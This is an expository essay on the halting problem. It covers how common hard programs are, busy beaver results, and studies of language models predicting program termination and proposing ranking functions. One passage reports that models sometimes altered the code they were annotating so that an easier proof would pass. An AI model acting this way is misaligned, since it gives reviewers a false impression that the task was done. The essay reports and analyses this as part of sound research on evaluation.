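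No known theorem shows that gradient training gives a network the properties of a logical inductor. A logical inductor sets its probabilities as prices in a market, and no polynomial-time trader can keep exploiting a pattern of errors in those prices. When a network trains on fresh, correctly labelled programs, a persistent error also keeps raising its loss. But the small weight changes that lower the average loss may never reach weights that remove the error, even if a short program could describe it.

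## How common hard programs are

Every halting predictor that always answers is wrong about infinitely many programs, but those programs can still be a tiny share of all programs. There are infinitely many multiples of a million, yet they make up only a millionth of the whole numbers. Whether errors about halting are rare in this sense depends on the programming language, and nobody knows the answer for the languages people use.

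### Counting programs by size

The *asymptotic density* of a set of programs is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of programs of size at most n that are in the set, if that limit exists. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, call a set *generic* if its density is 1 and *negligible* if its density is 0. They warn that a generic set may not look large in practice, because the fraction can approach 1 very slowly.

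A predictor may always answer and sometimes be wrong, as an ordinary trained network does, or it may never be wrong but sometimes abstain. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls a program *hard* for a predictor that gives a wrong answer or abstains on it. Hardness is relative to the predictor, because someone can always add the right answer for any one program to a predictor as an exception.

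A predictor that may abstain but must never be wrong is harder to build than one that must always answer but may make mistakes. The first kind can be converted into the second by replacing each "unknown" with "does not halt". It is then wrong only about the halting programs among those it used to skip, so its error rate is at most its old abstention rate. The reverse conversion may be impossible. In a language where one program in a million halts, always answering "does not halt" is wrong only one time in a million, but a predictor that must never be wrong might have to abstain on nearly every program.

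### Machines that fall off the tape

The best-known result supporting the view that errors can be rare is a theorem in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006). It concerns Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. Each machine has n states and a separate halt state. For each of the n states and each symbol the machine might read, 0 or 1, its rule table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. Each of the 2n entries has 4(n + 1) possible values, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) tables. The machine starts on the leftmost cell of a tape full of 0s. If it tries to move left from that cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

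Their predictor runs the machine until one of three things happens:

- If the machine halts, the predictor answers "halts".
- If the machine falls off the tape, the predictor answers "does not halt".
- If the machine enters a state it has already been in, the predictor answers "unknown".

The predictor takes at most n steps and is never wrong. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that the share of n-state machines for which it answers "unknown" shrinks to 0 as n grows.

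In a randomly chosen table, each entry is equally likely to move the head left or right. While the machine keeps entering new states, it uses only entries it has not used before, so the head follows a random walk. Half of all machines fall off the tape on the first step, and a classical theorem of George Pólya implies that such a walk eventually falls off with probability 1. About 8% of these walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and about 0.8% after 10,000. A machine with enough states is very unlikely to repeat one in its first 10,000 steps, so nearly all such machines fall off before they repeat a state.

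The "unknown" share shrinks slowly. Treating the moves as a random walk and the next state as a random choice gives a share of roughly 0.82 divided by the fourth root of n, which is 10% at about 4,600 states and 1% at about 46 million. A better algorithm could improve on this, but Valmari reports a proof that the share of hard machines cannot shrink exponentially fast, whichever kind of tape they use. Any machine has many larger copies, made by adding states that it never reaches, and a predictor that fails on the machine also has trouble with its copies. *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) extended this kind of result to many other properties of programs through an analogue of Rice's theorem.

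### Easy for trivial reasons

A machine that falls off the tape before repeating a state has done almost no computation. Any program that runs a loop twice returns to an earlier state, so Hamkins and Miasnikov's predictor abstains on it, including on the countdown and the plain loop, unless the program has already halted or fallen off. Hamkins and Miasnikov also proved that halting before repeating a state is very rare, so a predictor that answered "does not halt" for every machine would have an error rate approaching 0. If they had counted falling off as halting, answering "halts" for every machine would have worked just as well.

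Hamkins and Miasnikov caution against reading much into such results. They point out that if texts with syntax errors counted as C++ programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result" and illustrates it with an invented language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a SpaciousC++ program consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++, and otherwise it halts at once. Anything that can be written in C++ can also be written in SpaciousC++, yet a predictor that has learned nothing about C++ can correctly predict whether almost every program halts just by counting spaces.

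Other undecidable problems can also be settled for most inputs. In the Post correspondence problem, the input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. No algorithm can decide this for every list. But a solution has to begin with a pair in which one word is the start of the other, and random lists rarely contain such a pair. Gilman and colleagues use this to answer "no" for almost every input. For 20 pairs of words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, at most about one list in 2,500 remains undecided, according to their bound.

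On a tape that is infinite in both directions, a machine has no edge to fall off, so the random-walk proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov showed only that some fixed share of these machines is easy. About 13.5% (1/e²) of large machines have no rule that leads to the halt state, so they never halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether the easy share can approach 100%, and the question was still open in 2015.

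The closest later result is in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017). In a normalized machine, the first rules in the table may not refer to states with high numbers. Every machine has a normalized equivalent, so the restriction doesn't reduce what the machines can compute, but it makes a machine much more likely to stay among its first few states. Rybalov proved that no algorithm decides halting on a generic set of normalized machines, with either kind of tape. For unrestricted machines with a two-way tape, the question still appears to be open.

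### Languages in which errors never die out

Every useful program in SpaciousC++ is twice as long as it needs to be. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) rules out this kind of waste. It considers languages in which every string of bits counts as a program that takes no input. Such a language is *optimal* if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for that output in any other language. The fixed number may depend on the other language but not on the output.

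An algorithm's failure rate at n is the fraction of programs of up to n bits on which it gives a wrong answer or none. For every optimal language, Bienvenu and colleagues proved the following:

- For each algorithm, there is a positive constant that its failure rate exceeds at every large enough n.
- A single positive constant works for all algorithms at once, in the sense that each one's failure rate exceeds it at infinitely many n.
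- For any target above 0, some algorithm's failure rate falls below the target at infinitely many n.

The first two results also hold for algorithms that toss coins, if the failure rate is averaged over the tosses.

The proof uses K, the number of halting programs of up to n bits, which is enough to identify all of those programs. K is nearly incompressible, meaning that no description of it is shorter than n bits by more than a fixed amount. If K had a much shorter description, a program of up to n bits could combine that description with a small fixed routine that collects the outputs of all the halting programs and prints the first text not among them. This is impossible, because no program of up to n bits prints that text.

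Suppose an algorithm A fails on at most one in 2^d of these programs. The number of programs for which A answers "halts" is then close to K, and a correction of about n − d bits gives K exactly. A's code, the number d and the correction therefore describe K in about n − d bits plus an amount that depends on A. A failure rate of one in a million would shorten the description by about 20 bits. The description of K can be shortened only by a fixed amount, so d cannot keep growing and the failure rate cannot approach 0. If A is randomized, the same argument works with the sum of its probabilities of answering "halts" in place of the count.

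This floor on the failure rate is lower for longer algorithms, because the algorithm's code is part of the description of K. A single network can read only programs that fit in its window, so A would have to be something like a training recipe that builds a larger network for each increase in program length. If the recipe is a megabyte long (8 million bits), the argument rules out only failure rates below roughly 1/2^8,000,000.

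The proof obtains the constant that covers all algorithms at program lengths n whose binary digits begin with a description of the algorithm A, so A can be reconstructed from n. If the shortest description of A is one megabyte, such an n has millions of binary digits, and no physical computer could hold a program of length n. The failure rate might also be high at ordinary lengths, but this theorem doesn't establish that.

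The third result depends on the share of programs that halt. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that this share does not converge as program length n grows. It keeps returning close to some highest level, say 63%. An algorithm given a number just below that level, such as 62%, can search for lengths at which at least 62% of programs halt. At each of these lengths, it runs the programs until 62% have halted, then answers "halts" for those and "does not halt" for the rest. Few of the rest can still halt, because the share never rises much above 63% at large lengths. Nobody can compute the right number to build in, but some number works. Since the failure rate must also exceed the common constant infinitely often, an algorithm of this kind with a low enough target failure rate does well at infinitely many lengths and badly at infinitely many others.

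For predictors that never err, the outcome depends on further details of the language. Suppose that, for any other language, an algorithm that always finishes can translate its programs into this one, adding at most a fixed number of bits. For each text x, we can write a program that searches for a description of x less than half as long as x, and halts if it finds one. Few texts have such a description, so almost all of these programs run forever. Yet a predictor that never errs can confirm for only finitely many of them that they run forever. If it could do so for arbitrarily long texts, "the first text of more than a million bits that the predictor confirms" would be a very short description of a text that has no short description.

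The translation adds only a fixed number of bits, so these search programs make up at least a fixed share of all programs at every large length. A predictor that never errs must abstain on nearly all of them, while one that is allowed to err can be right about nearly all of them by answering "does not halt".

### Which languages meet the conditions

Nancy Lynch proved results of this kind in 1974. Valmari explains that Lynch treated languages as ways of numbering all programs, and found that the hard share can be almost anything if the numbering is unrestricted. With one numbering, the hard share approaches 100% for every predictor that never errs, while with another it approaches 0% for some predictor. Lynch obtained a positive lower bound only for numberings that are optimal in a strong sense. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) also addresses when halting is decidable on some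 generic, decidable set of programs.

In 2005 Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler used a different condition, which Valmari calls *frequent*. A language is frequent if, for every program, at least some fixed share of all longer programs of each size behave like that program. The diagonal argument then produces many errors. For any predictor of whether programs halt when given their own text, there is a contrary program that takes any text, runs the predictor on it and does the opposite of what is predicted. If a thousandth of all large programs behave like the contrary program, the predictor is wrong about all of that thousandth. Köhler and colleagues proved that, for programs paired with inputs in a suitable way, one positive constant again applies to all predictors at infinitely many sizes.

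Valmari could not determine whether C++ is frequent. Adding an unused string of text to a C++ program makes a longer copy of it, and the number of possible strings is enormous. But there are even more ways to add two strings with the same total length, and still more to add three. The copies with one string probably make up a vanishing share of all C++ programs, so they don't supply the fixed share that the definition requires.

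Even the choice of input can reverse the result. Suppose an interpreter stops reading at the end of the program proper and ignores anything after it. Most long texts are then short programs followed by junk. If the programs run without input, a finite table of answers for the short ones can cover 99% of texts of every length, or any other share below 100%. No such table is enough if each program receives its own full text as input, because the junk can then affect what the program does. Valmari proved that in this case there is a fixed positive share of texts, the same for all predictors, on which every predictor fails at least that often at infinitely many sizes.

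### One predictor and ever longer programs

By Lathrop's theorem, a learner can reach 1% error on any source of programs, but Bienvenu and colleagues say that no algorithm's failure rate approaches 0. These results are compatible because Lathrop chooses a time limit T to suit a fixed source, while Bienvenu and colleagues test a fixed algorithm on longer and longer programs.

Suppose the source picks a program of up to n bits at random, with every program equally likely. For n = 1,000, Lathrop's learner needs 299 correctly labelled programs to find a good enough time limit T with 95% confidence. For n = 2,000, it needs 299 new labelled programs, because the old T may be far too short. No computable rule can raise T with n and keep the error close enough to 0 at every large n, because such a rule would be a single algorithm of the kind that Bienvenu and colleagues rule out.

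A single source that covers all lengths doesn't bring back the difficulty. If it chooses length n with probability 1/2^n, programs longer than 20 bits have a combined probability of less than one in a million, so a predictor could fail on all of them and its average error would barely change. For someone who checks submissions to one website, the average error on those submissions is what matters. Someone who keeps the same predictor for years while programs get longer needs to know how its errors change with length. Density is also a poor guide to this, because people would write hardly any of the texts it counts.

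### Five-state and six-state machines

One can look for hard programs among small Turing machines by trying to determine whether each one halts on a blank tape. By Hamkins and Miasnikov's way of counting, there are 24^10 five-state tables, or about 63 trillion, though most differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. In 2024 an international online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every one. Aaronson reports in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the fifth busy beaver value is 47,176,870. The proof checker Coq has verified the proof. Any five-state machine that runs for more steps than this on a blank tape will never halt, so at a billion steps a second, a run of about a twentieth of a second settles whether a given machine halts.

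The collaboration used *deciders*, programs that either prove that a machine runs forever or abstain. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (2025) describes one for machines that repeat the same pattern while drifting along the tape. Another starts from the moment of halting and works out what the machine and tape could have looked like one step earlier, then two, and so on. This method can make it easy to settle whether a program halts even when its behavior looks chaotic. Machine number 55,897,188 in the project's list behaves in a very complicated way for at least 10,000 steps, but the backward search reaches a contradiction after three steps. The machine could therefore only have halted within its first three steps, and since it didn't, it runs forever.

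Six-state machines are unsolved. Contributors to BusyBeaverWiki keep lists of the machines that nobody has settled:

| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 28 May 2024 | 18,560 |
| January 2026 | 1,314 |

The earlier counts come from BusyBeaverWiki, which describes the last count as an informal list that counts equivalent machines once, so that count is not strictly comparable with the others. Its monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported another large cut in February 2026. AI systems have begun to contribute to the study of such machines. In October, Darth Sahara's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system had found and formally proved rules governing 11 Turing machines.

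At least one of the remaining machines, Antihydra, looks hard because deciding whether it halts means solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about repeatedly applying simple arithmetic to a whole number (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). Contributors found Antihydra in June 2024. It in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

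If even and odd numbers occur like the results of fair coin flips, Antihydra's counter tends to rise, and once it reaches 100, the chance that it ever falls to −1 is less than one in 10^21. A network that answers "does not halt" is therefore very probably right, but nobody has proved it, so a predictor that must never be wrong has to abstain. According to BusyBeaverWiki, similar probabilistic arguments suggest whether the machine halts for all but one of the machines it classes as mathematically hard.

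Some six-state machines do halt, but only after too many steps for any computer to simulate one by one. The record holder, found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the number of 10s in a second tower, whose value is the number of 10s in a third, and the third tower is the bound. People know that the machine halts because they proved rules that let them skip vast stretches of its run.

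Hard cases are very rare among small machines, but they occur in programs with only twelve rules. We can't infer from this census how common they are in ordinary software, because it counts every possible rule table once, whether or not anyone would want to run it.

### Measuring ordinary software

Gilman and colleagues compare undecidable problems with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Mathematicians have constructed inputs on which the algorithm takes exponential time, but people use it hundreds of times a day and it almost always finishes quickly. Programmers' experience with loops suggests that hard cases of the halting problem are also rare, but estimating how common they are would require a random sample from a defined source of programs.

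The sample has to keep the programs that no tool can settle. Researchers could run each program and apply sound proof tools to it, first for a minute, then an hour, then a day, and record the share still undecided each time. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs are undecided after a minute, 50 after an hour and 45 after a day. At most 4.5% of the sample is hard for this combination of tools given a day of computation, and the slowing decline suggests that more time alone would settle few of the rest. A new decider might still settle some of those 45, as new deciders did for complicated five-state machines.

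These figures would also put limits on a network's accuracy without an oracle. If the network is wrong about 10 of the 955 settled programs, it makes between 10 and 55 errors in the whole sample, an error rate of 1% to 5.5%. Repeating the measurement for programs of different lengths would show whether the undecided share rises with length, within the range of lengths people write. Repeating it over time would show whether the programs people submit change once they know that a predictor is checking them.

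## Whether models judge programs by meaning or by surface cues

Suppose a program sets x to 10 and keeps subtracting 2 until x is 0. It stops after five subtractions. If x starts at 9, x goes from 1 to −1 and the program never stops. A network that works out what the loop does will give opposite answers for the two versions, but one that has only learned that loops with shrinking numbers usually end will answer "halts" for both. The second network will still score well on any collection of programs in which such loops usually end.

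A *surface cue* is a feature of a program's text that tends to go with one answer, such as a loop with no visible exit. A network judges by *meaning* to the extent that its answers depend on what the program does when it runs. Every network that always answers is wrong about some programs, so judging by meaning can't require being right every time. The two ways of judging produce errors on different programs, but an overall score shows only how many errors there were.

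### Language models in a verification contest

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tested whether five language models could tell if a program terminates, meaning that it halts on every input it might receive. The test used 2,328 C programs from the software-verification contest SV-COMP 2025, about 66% of which terminate. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a certificate in the form of a graph of program states with a cycle that some run can follow forever. UAutomizer, one of the contest's verification tools, checked the certificates.

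The models date from 2025 or earlier, and all except GPT-4o wrote out reasoning before answering. The researchers used the same prompt for every model and did not train any of them for the task.

| Model | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Score, single answer | Score, ten votes | Valid certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
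| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The F1 columns are for single answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right, and recall, the share of programs of that kind that it identifies. An answer of "unknown" counts as a miss. A model that always answered "terminates" would get an F1 of 0.79 on terminating programs and 0 on the others, so the top two models score far higher than the 66% majority of terminating programs could explain. The last column gives the share of correct "does not terminate" answers whose certificate passed the check.

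The winning tool, PROTON, scored 3,685 out of a possible 4,079 in the contest. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, ahead of the tool UAutomizer at 3,334. The two models were not official entrants and ran on different hardware from the tools.

### When an answer pays

The contest gives 2 points for a correct "terminates" and deducts 32 for a wrong one. A correct "does not terminate" scores 1 point if its certificate passes and 0 otherwise, while a wrong one loses 16 points. "Unknown" scores 0.

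If a program terminates with probability p, given the information available to the model, answering "terminates" scores 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. If the program runs forever with probability q and the model's certificate passes with probability v, answering "does not terminate" scores vq − 16(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 16/(16 + v). This threshold would also be 94.1% if certificates always passed, but it is about 97.5% at GPT-5's pass rate of 41.4% and about 98.1% at CWM's 30.6%. At either rate, a model that assigns a 96% probability to a program running forever should therefore answer "unknown".

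The researchers told the models in the prompt that wrong answers lose points and recommended abstaining when in doubt. GPT-5 still abstained only 0.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3%. The researchers also applied a stricter abstention rule to the models' answers. They collected 20 answers per program, drew ten at random, ignored any "unknown" among them, and kept the verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise the final answer was "unknown".

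This rule raised GPT-4o's score from −5,145 to 546, although its F1 scores hardly changed and its share of "unknown" answers rose only from 26% to 30%. If every program carried the same weight, withdrawing 178 wrong "terminates" answers would be enough to produce this 5,691-point gain. GPT-5 gained only about 300 points, because its answers rarely disagreed with one another.

Voting removes errors that a model makes inconsistently, but not those it makes every time, and a misleading surface cue could easily produce ten identical wrong answers. The scores with voting are therefore good evidence about how to use an unreliable predictor, but they provide little evidence about whether it relies on a program's meaning or on surface cues.

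A single error can also change the rankings. The contest gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes, the smallest with 34 programs and the largest with about 1,820. One wrong "terminates" therefore lowers a score by about 548 points in the smallest category but only about 10 in the largest. GPT-5 leads UAutomizer by 186 points, so one more such error in the smallest category could erase its lead. The F1 scores are a more stable measure of how often the models are right.

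### Correct answers without valid certificates

GPT-5 identified nearly all the non-terminating programs, yet more than half of its certificates for them failed. It may have recognised these programs by their appearance without knowing which run goes on forever, or it may have known the reason and got a detail of the graph wrong. Its graphs never broke the formatting rules, so the mistakes were in the content, but one false statement about one state is enough to make a certificate fail. The researchers also used a single checker, whereas the contest accepts a certificate if any of several checkers passes it.

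A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers took 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs and asked models for a formula describing exactly which inputs make each program run forever. One program takes inputs x and y and loops while y is above 0. Each pass sets y to −x − 1 if x is negative, and otherwise subtracts 1 from y. When x is −2, every pass sets y to 1, so the loop never ends. When x is −1, the first pass sets y to 0 and the loop stops. The right answer is therefore "x < −1 and y > 0", not "x < 0 and y > 0". An automated prover checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the one written by human annotators.

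Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the formula right on its first attempt 87% of the time. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products and squares, the figure was 76.7%. I think this is the study's best evidence that a model was following the programs' arithmetic, because guessing would rarely produce an exact formula, whereas it can get half of yes-or-no labels right. However, the programs were short, and the prompt revealed that they could run forever.

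Claude's certificates in the contest's graph format were right for 80% of the first 40 programs, about twice its rate on the whole collection, so the format alone cannot explain most of the failures. A more likely cause is that other programs in the collection are longer and more complicated.

### What the contest results leave open

SV-COMP's programs and their correct answers are public, so a model may have been trained on them. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* gives several reasons to doubt that memorization explains the scores: the formulas were in a format not available online, GPT-4o did much worse than the reasoning models, accuracy fell as programs got longer, and renaming functions and variables made no difference.

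Accuracy clearly declines with program length. The programs that GPT-5 correctly called terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens, and those it wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500. A model that loses track of long executions would show this pattern, but so would a model that relies on surface cues, if cues become less reliable when a program has more parts. The researchers treat length as a rough stand-in for complexity and do not claim that it causes the errors.

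GPT-5's errors were also unevenly spread. It failed on about 15% of multi-threaded programs, where several sequences of instructions run at once, mostly by wrongly answering "does not terminate". It almost never failed on programs that mainly test loops, arrays or recursion. It failed on 1.3% of product-line programs, the largest group, which makes up 26% of the collection. A product line is a family of programs assembled from shared parts, so a rule that works for one member may work for many others, even if it has nothing to do with what the programs mean.

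The renaming test used a different, smaller set, the 230 short Python programs from *CWM*. It rules out revealing names as a cue, since a model that relied on them would have done worse once they were gone. But renaming doesn't change the structure of the code, which can also supply cues. The researchers left systematic rewriting of the programs to later work, and they describe their findings as an account of how current models behave on problems of this type, "rather than definitive evidence of general semantic reasoning capabilities".

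### How far surface structure can go

An older experiment gives an idea of how much a network can tell from a program's structure alone, without following its execution. Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, turned each program into a syntax tree, whose nodes are its loops, conditions, variables and operations. Each node starts with a code for its type, and each layer of the network adds information from the node's neighbours. After four layers, a node carries information only about nodes up to four steps away. The network then averages all the nodes and converts the average into an answer.

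Alon and David trained the network on 800 generated C programs. They labelled a program "nonterminating" if at least one of many generated inputs kept it running past a time limit, so slow programs that do terminate could be mislabelled. The test programs included 249 from SV-COMP 2022, with the contest's own labels. The better of two versions reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, which means it ranks a randomly chosen pair of one terminating and one nonterminating program in the right order about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

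In at least part of the contest's collection, local patterns in the text largely predict whether a program halts, so a good score on these programs is weak evidence that a model has followed their execution. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because the 249 programs came from four of the contest's groups, and because ranking pairs correctly is easier than giving a verdict on each program.

Alon and David also looked at which parts of the tree had the most influence. In an example with three loops, the strongest links joined each loop to the condition that controls it, which is a sensible place to look. But only the first loop ran forever, and the three loops' scores were too close together to single it out, so Alon and David trained a separate network to find it. Influence maps like this can show that a network attends to loops, but not that it identifies what a loop does.

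### Answering at once and answering after reasoning

The termination test in *CWM* evaluates the same model under different conditions. The researchers used a language model to translate C programs, each already known to terminate or not, into Python, and checked by hand that the answers still held. The tested model could answer that a program terminates or name an input on which it runs forever. The second answer earned credit only if the program was non-terminating and a run on the named input was still going after five seconds. Answering "terminates" every time would score 0.5.

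| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted to work step by step | Full reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | – |

CWM had the same weights in all three conditions, so what it could pick up from the text at a glance was not enough to reach 0.94 without working through the program. This counts against the simplest surface-cue explanation, in which the model matches the text to a familiar type and gives the usual answer. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because an immediate "does not terminate" also had to come with a suitable input, and a model could recognise the right verdict but name the wrong number.

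Qwen3-32B reached the same score without CWM's training on records of running code, so such training does not seem necessary to do well here.

The CWM team had expected termination to be difficult because it is undecidable, so the strong results surprised them. They also warned that the programs are small and self-contained, and that half of them don't terminate, whereas real systems may have hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each one that runs forever. If one loop in 1,000 never ends and a model classifies 94% of each kind correctly, it will raise about 60 false alarms and at most one correct alarm per 1,000 loops, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

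### Newer models and later contests

In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a task that leaves less room for lucky guesses. They asked the models for a *ranking function*, which in its simplest form is an expression that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and can't keep shrinking forever, so the loop has to end. A verification tool then checked each proposal.

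One of their examples is a loop that subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, repeating while x is above 0. If x starts at 1 and y at −5, x climbs to 16 before it falls, and the loop ends after 12 passes. Someone who saw only the first few passes might expect it to run forever. A ranking function for this loop has two phases. First −y shrinks until y is positive, and then x shrinks. Finding it requires noticing that the steady increase in y eventually makes x fall.

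Given up to six attempts per program, GPT-5.5 found valid ranking functions for 163 of 170 terminating C programs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 160. DeepSeek needed only one attempt for 145 of them. The models could not have achieved these results by guessing whether each program halts, because a tool had to confirm an argument about each loop.

Li and colleagues suggest that the programs and their ranking functions may have been in the training data, so the model may have recalled some of its answers. When they asked for the ranking function in its ordinary mathematical form, the model solved 312 of a larger set of 358 programs on the first attempt, against 302 for the main version, which asked for annotations in the code. They know of no public collection with annotations like theirs. Every program in the set terminates, so the experiment can't show how often a model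 would mistake a non-terminating program for a terminating one.

Li and colleagues use the same example to describe how a model can fail. While annotating the program, the model may change "subtract y from x" to "subtract 1 from x" and then offer x as the ranking function. The argument is valid for the altered program, which is easier. Across the 170 programs, their checks caught three alterations of the code, 16 incomplete arguments and five false ones.

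The contest has so far provided little evidence about language models. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that PROTON won the termination category again, with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points. According to Li and colleagues, the winning version contains a small language model, with about a billion parameters, trained to propose ranking functions. When they ran that model alone, it solved 15 of the 358 programs. The rest of PROTON could already solve all 15, so the win is a success for conventional analysis.

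### Networks that learned an easier rule

Studies of decidable tasks show more directly how a network can score well with the wrong rule. Researchers can get the correct answer for every input, so they can see exactly where a network fails. And if the network relies on a proxy, undecidability can't be the reason, because a correct procedure exists.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They showed that BERT could solve every problem of the kind they used if it had suitable weights, but training did not produce such weights. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the generator used for its training data, but much worse on problems from a different generator, although both generators drew on the same set of possible problems.

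BERT had learned statistical regularities instead of deduction. One is the number of rules. An extra rule can add conclusions but never remove any, so the answer is more often "yes" when there are many rules. This cue follows from the logic of the task, so it can appear without any mistake in building the data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such regularities from the data at once is not feasible. Halting has similar cues. A program that runs several loops one after another halts only if all of them end, so more loops give it more ways to run forever.

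A network may also learn part of the right rule. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studies networks trained on a calculation from the Collatz problem. The calculation starts with an odd number n and has two loops. The first replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 while n is odd, and the second halves the result until it is odd again. From 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. Both loops always end, so the task is decidable, but the network must produce the final number without writing out the steps.

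Accuracy depended on the base in which the researchers wrote the numbers. It was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 but only 25% in base 3. In every base, the networks learned groups of inputs in the same order, with each group sharing the same final binary digits. They were right on fewer than 1% of the inputs outside the groups they had learned. The final digits determine how many times the loops run. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and the three 1s at the end mean three passes through the first loop. In over 90% of the errors, the network had done the right arithmetic for the wrong number of passes.

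The final digits determine the length of the loops, so calling them a surface cue would be misleading. The networks had learned a correct method for some loop lengths and misapplied it to others. Whether a program halts depends on how many passes its loops make. A network that followed short loops correctly but misjudged long ones would look much like one that had learned halting if most of the test programs had short loops.

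*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines networks designed so that researchers can extract what they learn as readable Python code. On nine algorithmic tasks, some learned programs passed every sampled test but failed on counterexamples found by analyzing the code. One program counts seven occurrences correctly but can't report the result because seven is not one of its possible outputs. Researchers can't extract a large language model's method from its weights in this way, so evidence about such models has to come from better-chosen tests.

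### Tests that would separate the two explanations

If a model judges by meaning, rewriting a program without changing its behaviour should not change the answer, and a small edit that reverses the behaviour should. A model that follows surface cues will tend to fail one of these tests or the other. The loop that subtracts 2 from 10 can serve for both:

| Change to the program | Does it still halt? | Likely answer from a surface cue |
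|---|---|---|
| Add an endless loop in a branch that never runs | Yes | "Does not halt" |
| Replace "subtract 2" with "add 3, then subtract 5" | Yes | Unclear, because the familiar pattern is gone |
| Start from 9 instead of 10 | No | "Halts" |

Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran both kinds of test on networks that flag functions with security flaws. Whether code has such a flaw generally depends on what it does, so this task is closer to halting than the logic and Collatz tasks are. Accuracy fell when the researchers rewrote the test functions without changing their behaviour, and training on rewritten functions helped only with the same type of rewriting. The networks also could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, which often differ by only a few lines, although a network that had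 learned what makes code vulnerable should be able to. These detectors were trained for one purpose, so the result may not apply to language models that reason at length.

When researchers test a model by rewriting programs without changing their meaning, they need to count the programs it first judged correctly separately. A wrong answer that stays wrong after a rewrite is also stable, so an overall average would mix it with correct answers that stay correct. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) produced about 4 million rewritten programs from 2.1 million originals. The programs that the networks had first misjudged were more numerous and allowed more rewrites each, so they supplied at least 3.4 times as many of the rewritten versions as the others.

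For pairs with opposite behaviour, the natural measure is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both programs correctly. A model that ignores the difference between the two versions gives them the same answer, so it gets half the programs right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and a model with 94% accuracy and independent errors gets about 88%. If a model with 94% accuracy on ordinary programs scored far below 88% on pairs, it would be relying on features the two versions share.

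A pair can even consist of the same program text under two sets of rules. One of the loops in Alon and David's example subtracts 2 from d for as long as c is greater than d. If c starts at 10 and d at 0, the loop never ends when integers have no size limit, as in Python. If d is a 32-bit integer that wraps round to a large positive value when it gets too low, the loop ends after about a billion passes. A model that takes the rules into account should change its answer when the prompt changes them, and it can't base that change on cues in the program's text, which is identical in both cases.

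A model could pass all these tests by using a decidable proxy for halting. A model that accurately simulated every program for a limited number of steps would handle the rewrites and most of the pairs, and within that limit it would be judging programs by meaning. Adding longer and longer do-nothing loops, as in the test for a learned time limit, would show where the simulation stops.

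## What an external checker adds

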